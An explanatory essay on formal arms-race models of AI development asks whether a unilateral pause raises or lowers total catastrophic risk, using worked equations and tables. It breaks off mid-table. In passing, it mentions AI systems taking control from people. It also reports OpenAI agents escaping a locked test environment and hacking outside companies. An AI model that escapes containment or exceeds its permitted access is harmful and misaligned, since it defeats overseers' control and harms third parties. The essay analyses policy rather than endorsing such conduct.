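# Whether a unilateral pause in AI development raises or lowers total risk in arms-race models

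## What a unilateral pause is and how its effect on total risk is counted

A unilateral pause in AI development is a decision by one company or state to stop advancing the capabilities of its AI systems without an agreement that binds its rival. Supporters say a pause allows more time to make AI safe, while opponents say it lets a less careful rival win the race. Researchers have built formal models of such races since at least 2013, and their conclusions differ on how a pause affects total risk. Total risk is the probability of a catastrophe that harms both sides, whoever causes it.

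One argument for slowing down, made in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), is that the risk of AI systems taking control from people grows when development is very fast and less cautious. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a case against pausing alone in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises for its more dangerous systems. In the February 2026 version, it argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least protected projects would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept the argument in the August 2026 version, and said in both that this situation had not yet arisen.

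### Players, leads and payoffs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest version of the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has capability 0.9 and picks a safety level of 0.6, so its c − s is 0.3. A team with capability 0.7 can beat it by dropping its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a c − s of 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent, compared with 40 percent if the more capable team had won.

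With two players, the leader is the developer with the higher capability and the follower is the one with the lower capability. In the example, the team with capability 0.9 is the leader even though it loses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead uses "Leader" for whoever deploys first, so a leader in that sense cannot lose.

The lead is the distance between the leader and the follower, measured in capability (0.2 in the example) or in months. A follower who reaches in October what the leader had in April is six months behind. If the leader stops, the time the follower needs to catch up can differ from the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between two countries in which a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader who has stopped, because the follower has less and less to copy as it closes in.

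Armstrong and colleagues use the term "enmity" for how bad a team considers a rival's safe success. They give a team a payoff of 1 for its own safe success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e for a rival's safe success, where e is the enmity. A rival's safe success is therefore worth half as much as the team's own when e = 0.5, and is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what the other player does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If one goes to her favorite, the other's best response is to join her. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The friends have two, one at each shop. A race can also have two equilibria. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing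 to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues.

### Four ways of holding back

In public debate, people use "pause" for at least four policies that affect the race differently: a full stop, pacing, a delayed release and extra spending on safety.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put stopping and pacing on one scale. Each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed between the two. Pacing means advancing capabilities only as fast as safety measures improve, and in this model a firm that moves exactly along the threshold runs no risk. A full stop matters for a firm whose capability is already above the threshold,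 but the danger continues after the firm stops because its existing systems remain. If its capability is 0.6 units above a threshold that rises by 0.3 units a year, safety takes two years to catch up.

How much a developer learns about safety during a full stop depends on how it uses the time. Gan compares a pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers with one in which the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research. Gan assumes that at full speed the leader uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety research, and that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. The formula for safety learning then gives half the normal rate in the first pause and about 2.2 times the normal rate in the second, so two pauses of the same length can differ more than fourfold in what the developer learns.

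In a delayed release, a developer keeps building but withholds the result from the public. For example, Anthropic had not released its model Claude Mythos when it described the model's hacking abilities in April 2026, according to the July Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This kind of delay gives up revenue but preserves the developer's lead in capability, and it is less clear whether it lowers risk. One variant of Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a firm's internal capability creates danger only once the firm deploys it. An incident that Axios reported casts doubt on this assumption. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI then paused its own model training, which is closer to a full stop than a delayed release is.

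Extra safety spending need not slow capability research. Gan's "safety floor" diverts computing power from serving customers to safety research, so the developer loses revenue without slowing its capability research. Promised safeguards can work similarly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes protections that Anthropic has promised to maintain whatever its competitors do, including access controls for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Competition still discourages such spending, since the money has other uses. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expect companies to invest less in responsible development when they race against each other.

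### Catastrophe and a rival's victory

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival may overtake, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. War between nuclear powers and loss of control would harm both sides, so they count toward total risk. If a rival wins without a catastrophe, the loser is still harmed, perhaps badly, but that harm should be counted separately.

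Much of the disagreement over pausing comes from how people weigh losing control of AI against falling behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who find falling behind unacceptable could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Such officials would have an enmity close to 1. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American lead, feared that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues accept this fear as reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Enmity does not measure that harm, because it would come from the leader's own victory.

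A pause can lower the risk of catastrophe while raising the pausing state's risk of defeat. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each either pause or race toward superintelligence. The winner causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent if it raced and zero if it paused. When the leader's advantage and the uncertainty of the contest are both set at 0.1 in their formulas and both states race, the leader wins 73 percent of the time and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader wins 38 percent of the time, but the risk of catastrophe falls to 9.3 percent because only a win by the follower can cause one. The chance that the follower wins without a catastrophe rises from 23 to 53 percent.

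This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a racing leader is exactly as dangerous as a racing follower, so a change of winner does no damage by itself. The second is that a pausing state that wins is perfectly safe. Opponents of a unilateral pause mainly dispute the first assumption, that the rival is equally careful.

### An accounting in three terms

A simple accounting keeps these effects apart. It is bookkeeping and not a published result: it sorts the consequences of a pause without predicting any of them. Let p be the probability that the leader finishes first, a the risk of catastrophe when the leader finishes first, and b the risk when the follower does. Total risk is then

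R = pa + (1 − p)b

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, payoffs depend on who finishes first and on the safety level of the winner alone. Both factors matter because a rule that makes the leader safer can still make the world more dangerous. Other models, including Gan's, let both projects create danger along the way. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk cuts the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent.

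A pause changes the three numbers to p′, a′ and b′, and total risk changes by

R′ − R = p′(a′ − a) + (p′ − p)(a − b) + (1 − p′)(b′ − b)

The term p′(a′ − a) is the safety gained from making the leader's project less dangerous, which helps only if the leader still finishes first. The term (p′ − p)(a − b) is the change of winner, the added risk from making a more dangerous project more likely to finish first. The term (1 − p′)(b′ − b) is the rival's response, which can raise or lower total risk.

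If p = 0.8, a = 0.10 and b = 0.25, total risk without a pause is 0.13. In this example, the leader then pauses and halves its own risk to 0.05.

| After the pause | p′ | b′ | Safety gained | Change of winner | Rival's response | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps most of its advantage | 0.7 | 0.25 | −0.035 | +0.015 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Leader loses its advantage | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.025 | +0.045 | 0 | 0.15 |
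| Leader loses its advantage, rival relaxes | 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.025 | +0.045 | −0.050 | 0.10 |
| Leader keeps most of its advantage, rival cuts corners | 0.7 | 0.40 | −0.035 | +0.015 | +0.045 | 0.155 |

If the rival's own risk does not change, the pause breaks even at p′ = p(b − a)/(b − a′), which is 0.6 here. The pause therefore raises total risk only if it cuts the leader's chance of finishing first from 80 percent to below 60 percent. If the rival is more reckless, with b = 0.5, the break-even point rises to about 0.71, so a drop of about 9 percentage points is enough to cancel the gain in safety.

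The sign of the middle term depends only on whether the follower is more dangerous than the leader. Anthropic's argument holds only if b is larger than a. Gan introduces a difference by explicitly assuming that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. If the follower were more careful than the leader, with b = 0.05, a fall in p from 0.8 to 0.5 would lower total risk by 0.015 before counting any safety gained.

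The rival's response can outweigh both other terms, as the last two rows of the table show. A follower may take more care if it feels less pressure, or cut corners if it suddenly sees a chance to win. The leader can also help the follower take more care. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because neither side gains when the other loses control of its arsenal.

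The leader's own view of a pause includes the harm from a rival's victory. With the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's expected loss, compared with a certain safe victory of its own, is

R + e(1 − p)(1 − b)

where the added part is enmity times the probability that the follower wins safely. In the example this loss is 0.13 + 0.15e without a pause. With the pause in the table's top row it is 0.11 + 0.225e. The pause lowers total risk whatever the enmity, but it serves the leader's own interest only if e is below about 0.27. A leader with greater enmity would refuse a pause that makes a catastrophe less likely for both sides.

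## Which project the danger comes from

Suppose two developers each run a project with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. One stops for good, and the other carries on as before. Whether this makes the world safer depends on which projects can cause the catastrophe, an assumption modelers often settle in a sentence or two. The formula R = pa + (1 − p)b assumes that only the first project to finish can cause it. Other assumptions can reverse the effect of a pause even if the rival never reacts to it.

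### Four rules for the source of danger

The table applies four rules from published models to two cases. In the first, each project has a 10 percent risk. In the second, the developer that pauses has a 10 percent risk and an 80 percent chance of finishing first, while its rival has a 25 percent risk. Each cell gives total risk before and after the pause.

| Rule | Both projects at 10% | Rival at 25% |
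|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's project is dangerous | 10% → 10% | 13% → 25% |
| Every project adds its own independent risk | 19% → 10% | 32.5% → 25% |
| Only the capability frontier matters | 10% → 10% for level rivals | cannot arise, since level rivals are equally dangerous |
| Unsafe developers bear the risk privately | no shared risk | no shared risk |

Under the winner rule, which Armstrong and colleagues state in a footnote, if another team reached a disastrous AI first, that team would have won the race. A developer who stops for good leaves the win to its rival, so total risk in the second case rises to the rival's 25 percent. The rule suits a race that ends with the first powerful AI better than a longer contest, where a state that has lost might still build its own system and add to the danger. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model.

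If every project can cause a catastrophe, total risk depends on all of them, whichever one wins. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give each developer a probability of causing no disaster and multiply these probabilities. Two projects that are each 90 percent safe are then 81 percent safe together, which leaves a total risk of 19 percent. Stopping one project cannot raise total risk as long as the rival behaves as before. If the paused project has probability a of causing a catastrophe and the rival has probability b, the pause lowers total risk by a(1 − b), the chance that only the paused project would have caused one. This reduction shrinks as the rival becomes more dangerous. Stopping a project with a 10 percent risk when the rival's risk is 90 percent lowers the total only from 91 to 90 percent.

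In the right-hand column of the table, the same pause against the same reckless rival adds 12 percentage points of risk under the winner rule and removes 7.5 points under independent risks. The objection that a pause hands the race to a careless rival therefore holds only under the winner rule or something close to it, unless the pause also makes the rival behave worse. The choice of rule also mattered when Jensen and colleagues studied how the price of computing power affects safety. Their first two results held under both rules, but their later ones depended on which rule they used.

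Independence between the projects' failures is also a strong assumption. Developers train similar systems with similar methods, so a single undiscovered flaw could cause both projects to fail. If the two projects in the first case always failed together, total risk would be 10 percent with both running, and stopping one would not reduce it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing companies as separate sources of risk. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake, and their hazard rates add up. At full speed, their combined probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39 (1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75). Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. If one company stopped before the dangerous period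 began and the other two continued unchanged, the cumulative hazard would fall by a third and the probability would fall to about 60 percent. In the same model, a common rule that slows all three companies lowers the probability to 4.1 percent.

Under the frontier rule, the danger comes from the technology, regardless of who builds it. *Racing to Ruin* models disaster as if it struck when the most advanced firm crossed an unknown threshold. Once one firm has reached a level without disaster, a second firm can reach the same level at no extra risk. If two rivals are tied and one stops, the other advances the frontier at the same speed, so the pause changes nothing until the other slows down too. A pause by a follower that would never have taken the lead also makes no difference. Only a developer with a lead can hold the frontier still by stopping, and only until the follower catches up. The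 rule's weakness is that a second developer adds no danger however careless it is, which is hard to believe of accidents that depend on a company's own precautions.

Under the private rule, there is no shared catastrophe. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Developers who skip safety work move s times as fast, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its own gains. When the prize is large and close, everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe, provided that p > 1 − 1/s. But imitation favors safe behavior only above a higher threshold, p > 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from any safe one it meets. With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between them, developers skip safety work even though they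 would all do better if everyone did it.

A pause in this model protects the developer who pauses and leaves the rival's risk unchanged. A later version, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), ties the chance of disaster to the safety steps that the winning team skipped. But in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play an idealized AI race, the only harm from unsafe development is still a setback to the developer who chose it.

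### Danger from developing and danger from possessing

A pause stops some dangers at once and leaves others in place. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, and that danger ends when training ends. A model that is too capable for existing safety measures stays dangerous for as long as it is in use. Gan calls the first kind step hazard and the second state hazard, and combines them in one formula for a project's hazard rate:

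λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the project's capability, speed is the rate at which F rises, and S is the developer's stock of safety knowledge. The function h gives the danger of having a system at that capability, and k gives the danger of each further step. During a pause the speed is zero, so the second term drops out. The first term remains and shrinks only as S grows. In Gan's calibration, S grows by about 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies the hazard at any given capability by 0.36.

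Consider a project whose hazard rate is 2 percent a month, half of it from each source. A full stop cuts the rate to 1 percent immediately, and a year of safety research lowers it to 0.36 percent. The paused project still has about a 7 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during that year. In return, all later hazards the developer faces are 36 percent of their former size.

The pause lowers the project's own risk if the cumulative hazard still to come is larger than the current state hazard divided by the monthly growth rate of safety knowledge, assuming development afterwards follows the path it would have taken anyway. In the example, this threshold is 0.01/0.086, or about 0.12, which corresponds to an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. The threshold does not depend on the length of the pause.

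Delay can even be harmful in Gan's model. If all the danger comes from possessing AI, and is equally large at every level of capability, going more slowly only adds months of exposure. This result assumes that the danger ends when the most capable system is complete, for example because that system helps make its successors safe. Without that end point, finishing early would not reduce exposure.

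The danger has a different source in each of Fudenberg and Koh's two games. In *Racing to Ruin* it comes only from developing, so firms that stop can keep earning money from what they have built without further risk. In their later game, which has a rising safety threshold, the danger comes from possessing capabilities above that threshold. If one firm stops in that game while an equally advanced rival continues at full speed, the threshold never catches up with the frontier. With a top speed of 1 unit a year and a threshold that rises by 0.3 units a year, the gap between them grows by 0.7 units a year.

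When the projects' risks are independent, a unilateral pause also lowers total risk less if the paused project's existing systems remain dangerous. The fall from 19 to 10 percent assumes that the paused project becomes harmless. If its existing systems still have a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, total risk falls only to 13.6 percent.

### The cancellation effect

The source of danger also affects whether a developer wants to pause. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that a catastrophe that harms both sides equally can have no effect on the decision to race, however terrible it would be. In the model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. AGI is worth V if it stays under control, which happens with probability π. Otherwise, each state loses D. Deploying first also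 reduces a state's payoff by I, and the other state receives a share S of the prize.

A state that deploys first can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and a state whose rival deploys first can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. Waiting offers no protection, because the rival's AGI is just as likely to go wrong and the catastrophe harms both states. The advantage of deploying first is the difference between the two lines:

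(1 − 2S)πV − I

As long as the loser's share, S, is below one half, a state prefers to deploy first whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). This threshold doesn't include D, so the preference holds no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Even when deploying is better than waiting, it leaves a state better off than if nobody deployed only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). This second threshold does rise with D. Tan calls the values of V between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more if its rival goes first.

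Some numbers make this easier to follow. Let the winner take everything, so S = 0, and let π = 0.8, I = 10, V = 20 and D = 100. Deploying first is worth −14 and waiting is worth −20, so the state deploys. If D rises to 1,000, the values become −194 and −200, and deploying is still better by 6. The lower threshold remains at 12.5 while the upper one climbs from 37.5 to 262.5. This is why Tan finds that greater danger widens the suicide region. (The formal proposition subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the argument around it makes the direction clear.)

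Every state in the wider region would also have deployed if the catastrophe were smaller. A state for which AGI is worth 100 deploys in both cases, and the larger D only turns an expected gain of 50 into an expected loss of 130. The probability of catastrophe still affects the decision to deploy, because only the severity cancels. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the lower threshold doubles from 12.5 to 25, since the winner enjoys the prize only if the AGI stays under control.

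Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike preserves the peace. Waiting is therefore worth roughly zero, and the harm from war, D, still affects the choice between striking and waiting. With the same numbers, a successful first strike would have to be worth more than 37.5 to justify attacking when D is 100, and more than 262.5 when D is 1,000. A worse war deters a nuclear attack because a state can avoid the war by waiting, which it cannot do in Tan's model of the AGI race.

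A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a looser version of the argument, in which states race because they see certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. In the formal version, even a state that considered extinction a thousand times worse than defeat would race if it believed that its own decision had no effect on the risk.

### Where the cancellation fails

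That belief is the weak point. Let r be total risk if a state joins the race and q total risk if it stays out. Joining adds (r − q)D to the danger the state faces, so the danger cancels out of the choice between joining and staying out only if r and q are equal.

In Tan's model, r and q are equal because both states are equally careful and, under the winner rule, the game ends with the first deployment. With two independent projects that each carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, r is 0.19 and q is 0.10, so joining raises the risk by 0.09. Joining is then worthwhile only if its benefit to the state exceeds 0.09D, which is 9 when D is 100 and 90 when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore deters the state from joining again, even though the rival has not reacted.

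Roussel and colleagues also find that the severity of a catastrophe can deter racing, and they too assume that the danger comes from the winning project. A leader that pauses in their model can still win, and does so safely, so its pause lowers the shared risk. Under their formula, pausing is the leader's best response to a racing rival when the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 4.3 times the value of a safe victory. This figure assumes that the leader's advantage and the uncertainty of the contest are both 0.1 and that the loser gets nothing.

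The cancellation also fails if one side is more careful than the other. If the winner takes everything, the advantage of deploying first becomes

π₁V − I + (π₁ − π₂)D

where π₁ is the state's own probability of keeping AGI under control and π₂ is its rival's. For a state that believes itself the safer of the two, the last term is an extra reason to race, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With π₁ = 0.8, π₂ = 0.7 and D = 100, the premium is 10. That covers the whole cost of deploying, so the state would race even for a worthless prize. Greater danger now does encourage racing. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified moving fast by their own company's greater attention to safety. Two rivals can both believe this about themselves, but at least one of them must be wrong.

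Under the same formula, a state has less reason to go first if it believes its rival is more careful. If π₂ is 0.9, the prize must be worth more than 25 before the state prefers to go first, or more than 137.5 if D is 1,000. Much therefore depends on how accurately developers can judge each other's safety, since the effect of an error in either direction grows with D.

Losses that fall on the deployer alone do not cancel out, so a high enough private risk makes developers careful in the model of Han and colleagues. Tan proposes creating such a loss by making the first deployer post a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed unsafe AGI. A deposit of 2D would make the deployer as cautious as someone who counted the losses of both states. In the example with D = 100, this deposit raises the lower threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan concedes that no state or company could post twice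 the cost of a global catastrophe, and considers the idea most useful for accidents that society would survive.

The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy whatever the other state does. Tan defends it by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which states choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable. But the cancellation requires near certainty that the rival will deploy. In the numerical example, deploying beats waiting by 6 if the rival is certain to deploy. If a pause could instead lead the rival to stop too, nobody would deploy and both states would get zero. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of this is above 30 percent when D is 100, or above 3 percent when D is 1,000.

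If a pause has any influence on the rival, a worse catastrophe makes waiting more attractive. This also weakens Tan's prediction about "warning shots", limited AI disasters that some people expect to make states more cautious. Tan argues that such an event would raise estimates of D and leave the race unchanged, or even speed it up if each side trusted only itself. But a disaster that frightened both governments could also raise each one's estimate of the chance that the other would stop. When D is large, a small rise in that estimate could be enough to make waiting the better choice.

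## How the size of the lead changes the effect of a pause

A leader that pauses gives up some of its lead, so the effect of the pause depends on how large that lead was. In the models, a leader that pauses and then resumes racing does so more safely when it is far ahead than when it is barely ahead. This seems natural, and Anthropic's policy also makes a pause depend on the company's lead. But in some of the models, a leader that gives up racing altogether does so more safely when its lead is small.

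### The race when both sides know the lead

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. Suppose two teams race, each knows both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

If the leader picks a safety level s, the follower can finish first only with a safety level below s − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. Its best winning choice lies just under that level and is worth almost

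s − Δ

If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Losing is therefore worth

s(1 − e)

The follower holds back as long as winning is worth no more than losing:

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it picks exactly s = Δ/e. Total risk is then

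R = 1 − Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk is 60 percent. The follower's payoff is then 0.2 whether it wins or loses. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level of 0.3 and get a payoff of 0.3, more than the 0.25 it would get by losing. With an enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. The follower never wins in this model, but the leader cuts corners on safety because the follower could otherwise win.

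The formula applies to leads smaller than the enmity. If the lead is larger, the follower prefers to lose even when the leader takes every precaution, so the risk is zero. When enmity is below 1, the model also has equilibria in which the leader chooses a lower safety level, anywhere from Δ/e down to Δ, because it expects a more reckless rival. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest equilibrium, as do the calculations below.

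### Standing still and then racing

Armstrong and colleagues do not study pauses. The two pause calculations in this section use their model but are not published results.

Suppose the leader stands still while the follower gains d units of capability, and then both race. The distance between them is now |Δ − d|, and the risk becomes

R = 1 − |Δ − d|/e

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the risk without a pause is 60 percent. If the follower gains 0.2 during the pause, the risk rises to 80 percent. If it gains 0.4, the rivals are level and the risk reaches 100 percent, because each team tries to win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the other until neither takes any. If the pause continues, the follower moves ahead and the risk falls again, because the new leader can use its lead to take more precautions. The risk returns to 60 percent when the follower has gained 0.8, twice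 the original lead. Beyond that point the pause lowers the risk, but only because the rival is now far ahead.

In this model, a leader whose lead is larger than the enmity can pause briefly without raising the risk. With a lead of 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk stays at zero as long as the follower gains no more than 0.2. If the follower gains 0.4, the lead shrinks to 0.3 and the risk rises to 40 percent.

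The calculation leaves out the main reason for pausing, which is to learn how to make AI safer. One way to add it is to let safety research reduce the speed that precautions cost. If each unit of safety costs both teams k units of speed instead of one, the same steps give the leader a safety level of (Δ − d)/(ke). The pause then breaks even at

k = 1 − d/Δ

A pause lowers the risk only if it reduces the burden of precautions by a larger percentage than it reduces the lead. The same absolute loss is therefore easier to make up for when the lead is large. If the follower gains 0.1, the burden must fall by more than 25 percent for a leader that was 0.4 ahead, but by more than 50 percent for one that was 0.2 ahead.

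Evenly matched rivals are dangerous in this race because it ends with one winner, whose precautions decide the outcome. A shrinking lead need not add danger in models where the danger has a different source. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a rising safety threshold, the hazard depends on how far the most advanced firm is above the threshold. Under one strategy, the leader pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up.

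In Gan's calibrated race between two countries, slowing the leader can raise total risk even though there is no sudden finish in which only the winner matters. The ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and the follower's contribution from 13 to 47 percentage points. A milder rule makes the leader do its research with an AI model some months old. This lowers the leader's risk, considered alone, from 75 to 68 percent, but when the follower is racing, the global probability rises to 87 percent, including 36 points from the follower's project.

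Gan also compares how slowly the leading country can go and still stay ahead until it finishes. At the slowest such pace, it gives 0.85 percent of its computing power to capability research, and the global probability of catastrophe is 72 percent. At 2.5 percent, the probability is 57 percent, the lowest in this comparison. Both figures are lower than the 80 percent for an unrestrained race, so a country with a large enough lead can reduce total risk by slowing down. But the risk is higher if it slows down as far as its lead allows than if it keeps some of the lead in reserve.

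### Committing to full safety

The leader could instead bind itself to a safety level of 1 and accept whatever delay this causes. Roussel and colleagues also represent a pause in this way, as a choice of maximum safety at the cost of speed. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the follower can now finish first with any safety level below 1 − Δ. Winning is worth almost 1 − Δ to it and losing is worth 1 − e, so it enters the race whenever the lead is smaller than the enmity. It picks a safety level just under 1 − Δ, and total risk becomes

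R = Δ

When the lead is small, the follower is careful because it can beat a fully cautious leader without giving up much safety. A follower 0.2 behind can win with a safety level of almost 0.8, but one that is 0.6 behind has to drop to 0.4.

The commitment lowers total risk if Δ is less than 1 − Δ/e, which means

Δ < e/(1 + e)

With an enmity of 1, the commitment lowers the risk when the lead is below 0.5 and raises it when the lead is above 0.5. For example, it cuts the risk from 80 to 20 percent at a lead of 0.2, but raises it from 40 to 60 percent at a lead of 0.6. With an enmity of 0.5, the threshold falls to a lead of one third. The leader's restraint reduces risk the most in a close race, because the two teams would otherwise drive each other to take almost no precautions.

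The three-term accounting separates the effect of changing the winner from the effect of the follower's response. The commitment always changes the winner from the leader to the follower. At a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the follower could have beaten the racing leader only by taking no precautions, so the change of winner adds 20 percentage points of risk. The follower's response then removes 80 points, because it no longer has to forgo precautions to win. At a lead of 0.6, the change of winner adds 60 points and the response removes only 40. In general, for a lead Δ and an enmity e, the change of winner adds Δ to the risk and the response removes 1 − Δ/e.

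Total risk leaves out what the leader loses when its rival wins. With an enmity of 1, the leader considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If it races with a lead of 0.2, it has a 20 percent chance of winning safely. If it commits to full safety instead, its rival wins safely 80 percent of the time. The leader's payoff then falls from 0.2 to zero, even though the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80 to 20 percent.

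With less enmity, the leader may want the commitment too. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, racing gives the leader a payoff of 0.2. Under the commitment the follower wins at a safety level of almost 0.9, and the leader values a rival's safe win at 0.5, so it gets 0.45. In general the leader gains if

e(1 − e)(1 − Δ) > Δ

which can happen only when the lead is below 0.2.

Even this leader would not stay at full safety if it were free to change its choice. Once the follower has settled on a safety level of almost 0.9, the leader can win by lowering its own level to just under 1, and winning at that level is worth more than twice as much to it as losing. The follower would respond by lowering its own safety a little, the leader would go a little lower again, and so on until the follower no longer gains by going lower. Armstrong and colleagues call this the ratchet effect. A follower that expects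 it has no reason to start at almost 0.9. The benefit of the pause therefore depends on something that deters or prevents the leader from resuming the race, and on the follower knowing this.

A pause that the leader can end at any time is closer to the standstill, which raises risk until the follower has gained twice the lead. A leader's commitment to pause would therefore help most in a close race, but breaking it would also be most dangerous there. At an enmity of 1, if a leader that is 0.2 ahead stops, lets its rival draw level and then starts racing again, the risk rises from 80 to 100 percent instead of falling to 20 percent.

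### When the rivals do not know the exact lead

The sharp results above assume that developers know the size of the lead, which they rarely do. If the follower knows it exactly, it can pick the highest safety level that still wins, and the leader can pick the highest level that still deters the follower. If both sides know only the average lead and a range around it, any safety level they choose gives them only some chance of finishing first.

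Suppose that enmity is 1, that the expected lead is m, and that the true lead is equally likely to be anywhere within w of m. Each team then lowers its safety level until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra chance of a disaster if it does win. Armstrong and colleagues solve their case of uninformed teams in the same way. Here the leader ends up with a safety level of w + m/3 and the follower with w − m/3, and total risk is

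R = 1 − w − m²/(9w)

The formula applies when both safety levels lie between 0 and 1. The table compares known leads with leads that may be up to 0.3 higher or lower than expected. In the "standstill" column, the leader stops until its expected lead is gone and then races.

| Expected lead | What the teams know | No pause | Standstill | Full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Exact lead | 80% | 100% | 20% |
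| 0.2 | Lead within 0.3 | 69% | 70% | 41% |
| 0.6 | Exact lead | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.6 | Lead within 0.3 | 57% | 70% | 38% |

Losing a lead adds much less risk when the teams are uncertain who is ahead. Losing a lead known to be exactly 0.2 raises the risk by 20 percentage points, but losing an uncertain one raises it by less than 2. The rivals were never sure who was ahead, and even when two teams look level, they still have a reason to be careful. Either may be well ahead without knowing it, so neither has to drop every precaution to have a chance of winning.

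Uncertainty about the lead also changes the result when the leader commits to full safety. When everyone knows that the lead is 0.6, the commitment raises the risk from 40 to 60 percent. When the lead could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, the commitment lowers the risk from 57 to 38 percent, because the follower no longer knows how many precautions it must drop to win. It chooses a safety level of 0.35, wins only 58 percent of the time, and otherwise loses to a fully safe leader. At the smaller expected lead, the commitment still helps, but less than before, since the follower gives up some safety to be more certain of winning.

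These numbers are based on one shape of uncertainty and the highest enmity, so they illustrate the direction of the change but not its size in any actual race. They are also not enough to determine whether rivals should know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a race safer when teams start with equal prospects, but in the table uncertainty raises the risk of an unpaused race from 40 to 57 percent when one team is far ahead.

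In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the lead only tilts the odds of winning, and a larger lead always makes the leader's pause more useful. With the uncertainty of the contest again set at 0.1, their formulas give the following results when the leader pauses and the follower races:

| Lead | Leader's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12.3% |
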